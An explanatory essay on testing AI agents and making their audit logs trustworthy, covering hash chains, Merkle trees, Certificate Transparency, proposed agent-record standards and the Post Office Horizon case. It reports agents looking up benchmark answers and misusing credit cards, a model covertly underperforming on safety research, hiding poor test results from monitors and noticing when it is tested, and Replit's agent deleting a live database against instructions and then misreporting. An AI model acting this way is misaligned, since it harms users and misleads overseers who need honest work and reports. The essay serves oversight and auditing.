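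A common harness makes it easier to tell what caused a difference in scores. For example, Kapoor and Stroebl found that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most cases, although developers often increase it in the hope of better answers. If each developer had tested a different level of effort on its own equipment, a drop like this could easily have been blamed on the equipment.

The researchers also searched the transcripts, with help from a language model, and found behaviour that the scores did not show. Some agents had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, instead of solving the task. A correct answer from such an agent may be weak evidence of its ability. In flight-booking tasks, some agents had misused credit cards. A score that counts only completed tasks is the same whether an agent wrongly charges a card or simply fails to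 make a booking, but the difference would matter a great deal to a customer.

The transcripts contain 2.5 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 60 years to read full-time. Kapoor and Stroebl published them so that others could look for more, but any search of this size has to rely on software, which may miss things.

The leaderboard has since grown. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) counts 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but only nine of the models appear on every benchmark. The harness can hold everything except the model and scaffold constant, but many combinations of the two are missing because the runs are expensive. Suppose model A scores 50% with one scaffold and model B scores 55% with another. If B's scaffold usually adds eight points compared with A's, A is probably the better model.

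### An agent that doesn't do its best

All these controls concern what an agent can do during a test, so an examiner can't use them to certify that it tried hard. A proctor can't certify that about a student either, but this rarely matters because most students want good marks. An examiner can't assume that an AI model wants to do well.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles, so they compared its performance on matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the task description presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when the description presented it as research on making AI more capable. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

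The environment could be sound in both cases and still give a misleading result. Someone who saw only the safety version would have concluded that Astra could complete 10% of the items, and checking its tools, time or network access would not have corrected that. OpenAI's monitoring systems also mostly missed the behaviour. Comparing the two sets of runs exposed it because the tasks were matched. If the safety tasks had also been harder, or the model had had less time for them, that difference could have explained the gap.

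OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. The gap grew during training, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. It also said that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. An examiner can record a refusal but may mistake a model's covert underperformance for a lack of ability, even if its doubts are reasonable.

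There were warnings in September. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI stressed that these findings came mostly from runs in which researchers had told the model to behave this way, and said that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The November results are more troubling in one respect, because the underperformance appeared without such instructions.

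Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra's written reasoning referred to being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Apollo Research, an independent company that tested Astra before its release, gave its results less weight for this reason. A more tightly controlled environment might make the problem worse if it looks less like ordinary use.

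For these reasons, a success in a controlled run is better evidence than a failure. ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5 is good evidence that the system can solve a problem like that without human help. Its rejected answer to Problem 4 is weaker evidence that it can't solve that one, since a run can also fail because of a timeout, a small budget or a lack of effort. Mathematicians can accept this because they mostly want to know what the systems can do. It is a more serious problem for a safety tester whose only evidence that a model can't do something dangerous is failed runs. Matched tasks like OpenAI's can help only if the model does better on one version than on the other. If it holds back equally on both, the scores will agree and the tester will see nothing wrong.

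## What audit logs prove and what they leave out

Researchers can review an agent's test runs because the test software keeps transcripts. Most agents work without an examiner, often in companies that may want to know months later who approved a payment or why a file disappeared. Those companies have to rely on an audit log, a list of events recorded as they happened.

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent handle refunds, and one morning's log has four entries:

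1. 09:00: read a complaint from customer 118
2. 09:01: looked up the order
3. 09:02: refunded £40
4. 09:03: emailed the customer

The log is authentic, because the shop's software wrote and signed it, as it was supposed to, and nobody has changed it since. But it isn't true, because the third entry gives the wrong amount for the agent's refund, which was actually £400. The log also leaves out that the agent opened another customer's file, so it is incomplete.

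An auditor can check the signature on a log entry from her desk, but to find a wrong amount, she needs something outside the log, such as a shop's bank statement. She also has to know what the log was supposed to include, since no log records everything.

### Four entries and their hashes

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable by including each entry's hash in the next one. If e₁ to e₄ are the refund agent's entries and H is the hash function, the software computes

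h₁ = H(e₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

h₄ = H(h₃, e₄)

If someone later changes £40 to £30 in the third entry, h₃ and h₄ both change. An auditor who wrote down h₄ that morning will see that it no longer matches. Whoever controls the log can recompute both hashes after the edit and produce a new chain with no visible fault, so the auditor catches the change only because she kept the old h₄ where the log's keeper couldn't reach it. She also needs it to detect a deletion at the end, since removing the fourth entry leaves a valid chain of three.

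Checking one early entry against the latest hash means working through every later entry, which is slow in a long log. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs, as in the four-record example in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*. For the refund log, the software first hashes each entry, then each pair of hashes, until one is left:

A = H(e₁), B = H(e₂), C = H(e₃), D = H(e₄)

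E = H(A, B), F = H(C, D)

R = H(E, F)

Suppose the auditor has saved only R and wants to check that the third entry is in the log. The log's keeper gives her the entry and the hashes D and E. She hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get F, and combines E with F. If the result is R, the entry is in the log exactly as she sees it. The keeper had to supply two hashes for a log of four entries, and would have to supply about 20 for a log of a million.

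She can also check that the log has only grown. Suppose the agent adds four more entries, and the tree built from those four has the top hash S. The new top hash for the whole log is then H(R, S). The keeper gives her S, and she hashes it with the R she saved. If the keeper had changed any of the first four entries, her result would not match the new top hash.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach describe a tamper-evident log whose keeper doesn't have to be trusted. Auditors repeatedly ask the keeper to prove that old entries are still there and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. Crosby and Wallach measured more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second, so speed is rarely a good reason not to audit. Their design protects events recorded before the keeper became dishonest, and they assume that whoever sends the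 events is honest.

Neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree shows that every event was recorded. If the refund agent never reports opening the other customer's file, the log will omit that access and every hash will still be correct.

### Why website certificates end up in public logs

Certificate Transparency deals with missing entries better than most logs do. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser relies on a certificate from a company called a certificate authority, which vouches that the site's key belongs to the bank. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued a false certificate for Google, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. The false certificate came to light more than a month later.

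Certificate authorities now submit their certificates to public logs built on Merkle trees. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate. Under *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the operator can't provide it, the timestamp is evidence against the operator. The browser can load the page without waiting for this check.

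Outsiders can monitor these logs for changes and for suspicious certificates. Google, for example, knows which certificates it requested, so it can spot one it didn't request. A dishonest log operator could show Google one version of the log and everyone else another, each with valid hashes, so the outsiders also have to compare the top hashes they receive.

Authorities submit certificates to the logs because browsers such as Chrome and Safari generally reject public certificates without timestamps from approved logs, not because the hashes force them to. A false certificate that an intruder keeps out of the logs is therefore of little use against those browsers. Most logs have no rule that blocks unrecorded actions, so the refund agent can open a customer's file whether or not anyone records it.

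### Replit's agent and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he couldn't recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. Lemkin tried anyway, and it worked. He also complained that the agent had made up data and misreported test results.

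Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating the databases used in development from live ones.

The agent's statement about the rollback was false, though it may have been a mistake rather than a lie. People quoted the agent's statement that it had "panicked" as a confession, but the agent generated that text just as it had generated the claim about the rollback. Better evidence came from the database, which was empty until Lemkin restored it. A tamper-evident log of the conversation would only have preserved the false statement word for word.

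It therefore matters a great deal who writes the log:

| Who writes it | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | A summary of what it did | It can leave things out or make them up |
| The software around the agent | A program that saves each command on its way to the database | It misses commands that take another route, and its owner can edit the record before signing it |
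| An independent system | A bank that records each refund request it receives | It sees only its own part of the job |

The software around the agent is usually the most practical place to record the log, because it can save commands as the agent issues them. But the company that runs this software may be the one under suspicion. If a customer complains about a refund, a log that the shop wrote and signed is still only the shop's account of what happened. In a report on managing the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend that continuous monitoring run independently of the agent instead of relying on the agent's own reporting.

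### A common format for agent records

Companies store agent logs in different formats, which makes them hard to compare. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format. A record can contain messages, tool calls and their results, the model's written reasoning, and system events. Software then signs the whole record.

In the IETF proposal *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz and colleagues write that a valid signature "does not guarantee the truthfulness of its contents", and that an agent controlling its own recording can omit or falsify entries. The slides introducing the proposal claim more than this, promising "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". The proposed format has a field that names the recording tool separately from the agent, so a reader can at least ask whether to trust that tool.

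The software signs the log when the conversation ends or at set checkpoints, and nobody can detect a change made before then. If it signs once an hour, someone who takes over the software after 50 minutes can rewrite the record of all 50. As with signed photographs, an outside service or a public log has to confirm the signer's date. Otherwise, a signer who wants to disown a record can more easily claim that somebody stole the key.

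*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) addresses the problem of self-reporting by having every party keep records. In one example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. If each party records the request it received and what it passed on, under a shared identifier, an auditor can find where "cheap" was dropped from the request.

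This is much stronger evidence than any one agent's account, because the airline's record describes what it received, whatever the booking agent says it sent. But Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. They also allow each agent to run its own store of records, which is convenient but requires more trust in that agent's operator.

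Both proposals are individual drafts, which their authors can revise or abandon, and neither is a standard yet. The IETF declined a request for a session on the subject on July 6, 2026, according to the document history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026).

### No change without a record

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, try to make a missing entry impossible, at least for actions that change something. They work for AlphaBitCore, a company, and their design separates jobs that one program often does alone. For the refund agent it would work like this:

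1. The agent proposes a £40 refund.
2. A gateway checks the proposal against a contract that says what the agent may do, then signs a decision to allow or refuse it.
3. If the gateway allows the refund, a component called the effector prepares to make it. Only the effector has the password for the payment system.
4. The effector sends the event to a recorder and waits for a signed receipt.
5. The effector pays the customer.

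Browsers enforce certificate logging in a similar way, by refusing certificates without a timestamp. Here, no payment can happen without a log entry if only the effector has the password and it always waits for the receipt. A validator then checks the record against rules, for instance that every change has a matching permission and that nothing changed after a refusal.

Rhodes and Kang list seven assumptions:

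| Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge a signature | A flaw in the cryptography |
| Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | A flaw in the cryptography |
| The gateway is sound and its key is safe | An intruder who approves anything |
| The recorder is sound and its key is safe | An intruder who rewrites history |
| Every relevant change enters the record before it happens | A leaked password that lets another program make payments |
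| Each step lists everything it depended on | A program that reads a setting nobody declared |
| The recorder's clock never runs backwards | A faulty clock |

They prove a limit on the chance p that an attacker gets a record past the validator when one of the system's guarantees has failed. The proof takes a sound gateway and recorder for granted. In simplified form,

p ≤ c + m + d + t

Here c is the chance of breaking the cryptography, which should be negligible, m is the chance of a missing event, d is the chance of an undeclared input, and t is the chance of a clock fault. If m is one in 1,000, d is one in 500 and t is one in 10,000, the limit is about 0.0031, or three in 1,000. Better cryptography would hardly lower it, so a company would have to protect its passwords better instead.

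The seven assumptions are demanding, but writing them down lets an auditor check them, for example by finding out who has the payment password. The guarantee of a complete record covers lasting changes and outside effects, so the log might not show that an agent looked at the wrong customer's file. Because the entry comes before the payment, a crash between the two could leave a record of a refund that never reached the customer.

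On one computer, the prototype raised the time for a single action from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, and for a batch of 50 parallel actions from 61.2 to 63.9 milliseconds. It rejected all the tampered records in the tests, including some that skipped the gateway and others with altered, reordered or deleted entries. Rhodes and Kang say this confirms that the mechanism works, not that it is secure, because the rules reject such records by construction. They also point out that if the contract permits something harmful, the agent can do it and still produce a valid record.

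*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a signed record for research funding that links an applicant's file to the model, the scoring rules and the resulting score. Applicants could hash their own copies of what they submitted to check whether the agency evaluated the right file. Bicakci similarly concedes that this check wouldn't tell them whether the score was fair.

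### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, judging whether people can repay loans, and watching for cheating during exams. A coding agent like Replit's would not normally count as high-risk.

The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, the Act requires the log to record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers and the organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law requires otherwise. Authorities can ask providers for these logs.

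The Act entered into force in August 2024, but these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and toys.

Bengio and colleagues see regulators in several countries converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. The rules may be heading that way, but Article 12 doesn't mention tamper-evidence. A company could keep its logs in an ordinary file that its administrators can edit and still argue that it had met the article's wording.

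### The Post Office and Horizon

Judges in England had to decide how far to trust computer records long before AI agents existed. From 1999, the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran many of these branches as small businesses, had to cover any losses they were responsible for. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster repay it, and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, most of which the Post Office brought itself.

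Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, found this rule impractical, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A defendant could challenge the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of Horizon's faults.

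Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in Surrey. At her trial in 2010, her lawyers argued that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, might be at fault and asked for more of its data. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled on Horizon's reliability in a case that 555 claimants had brought against the Post Office. He found that the original version, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that bugs in the system had caused false shortfalls. Its replacement was better but at first still had many bugs. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the manager knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

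A record can be unaltered and still be wrong. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash to another branch. The screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts showed that £32,000 had arrived, which left an apparent shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu kept an archive of branch transactions with checksums, which work like hashes, to reveal later changes. The checksums could have confirmed that nobody had tampered with the four entries, but counting the cash would have given better evidence, because three of the entries described transfers that never happened.

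The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by law in 2024. Sir Wyn Williams, who leads the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

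The Post Office failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults, and a better rule of evidence wouldn't have made it honest. But the presumption that the computer system worked made that failure much more damaging, because prosecutors didn't have to start by showing that Horizon was reliable.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform the presumption, and it closed the call that April without having changed the law. It wanted to distinguish complex systems like Horizon from routine evidence such as text messages and breathalyser readings. That is sensible because the old rule had created work even when nobody seriously doubted the computer. Any replacement should also give defendants access to a system's error reports, because Misra couldn't have found Horizon's bugs by studying her own branch's accounts.

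### Privacy, storage and too much to read

A log of an agent's work also records the activity of the people who use the agent, so an employer could read what each worker asked, how often and at what time of day. Even a list of who has read the logs contains personal data. Birkholz and colleagues warn that prompts may include confidential business information, that tool requests may contain passwords, and that a model's written reasoning may include guesses about someone's health or politics. They recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, twice the EU's minimum, but acknowledge that privacy principles favour deleting personal data promptly.

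One compromise is to publish only a hash and keep the text private. The company can later delete the text without changing the rest of the log, but then nobody can find out what was in the entry. A plain hash can also reveal a short entry. If the only possible entries are "approved" and "refused", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches, so the software has to add a secret random number before hashing.

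Audit logs take up little storage. Rhodes and Kang estimate that 10,000 standard jobs a day would produce about 330 megabytes of compressed entries in 30 days. Storing the documents and web pages that an agent reads could take ten to a hundred times as much space, or about 3 to 33 gigabytes, which still fits on an ordinary laptop.

Reading it all is much harder. An auditor could read a random sample of sessions, but like the manufacturer who tests 100 tablets, she would probably miss a rare error. Software can search every session, but only for problems somebody has already thought of.

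Comparing two independent records takes less reading. The shop's software could check every refund in the agent's log against the bank's records and show people only the entries that don't match. This would expose the £400 refund within a day or so. It wouldn't reveal that the agent had opened another customer's file, unless the customer database kept its own log.
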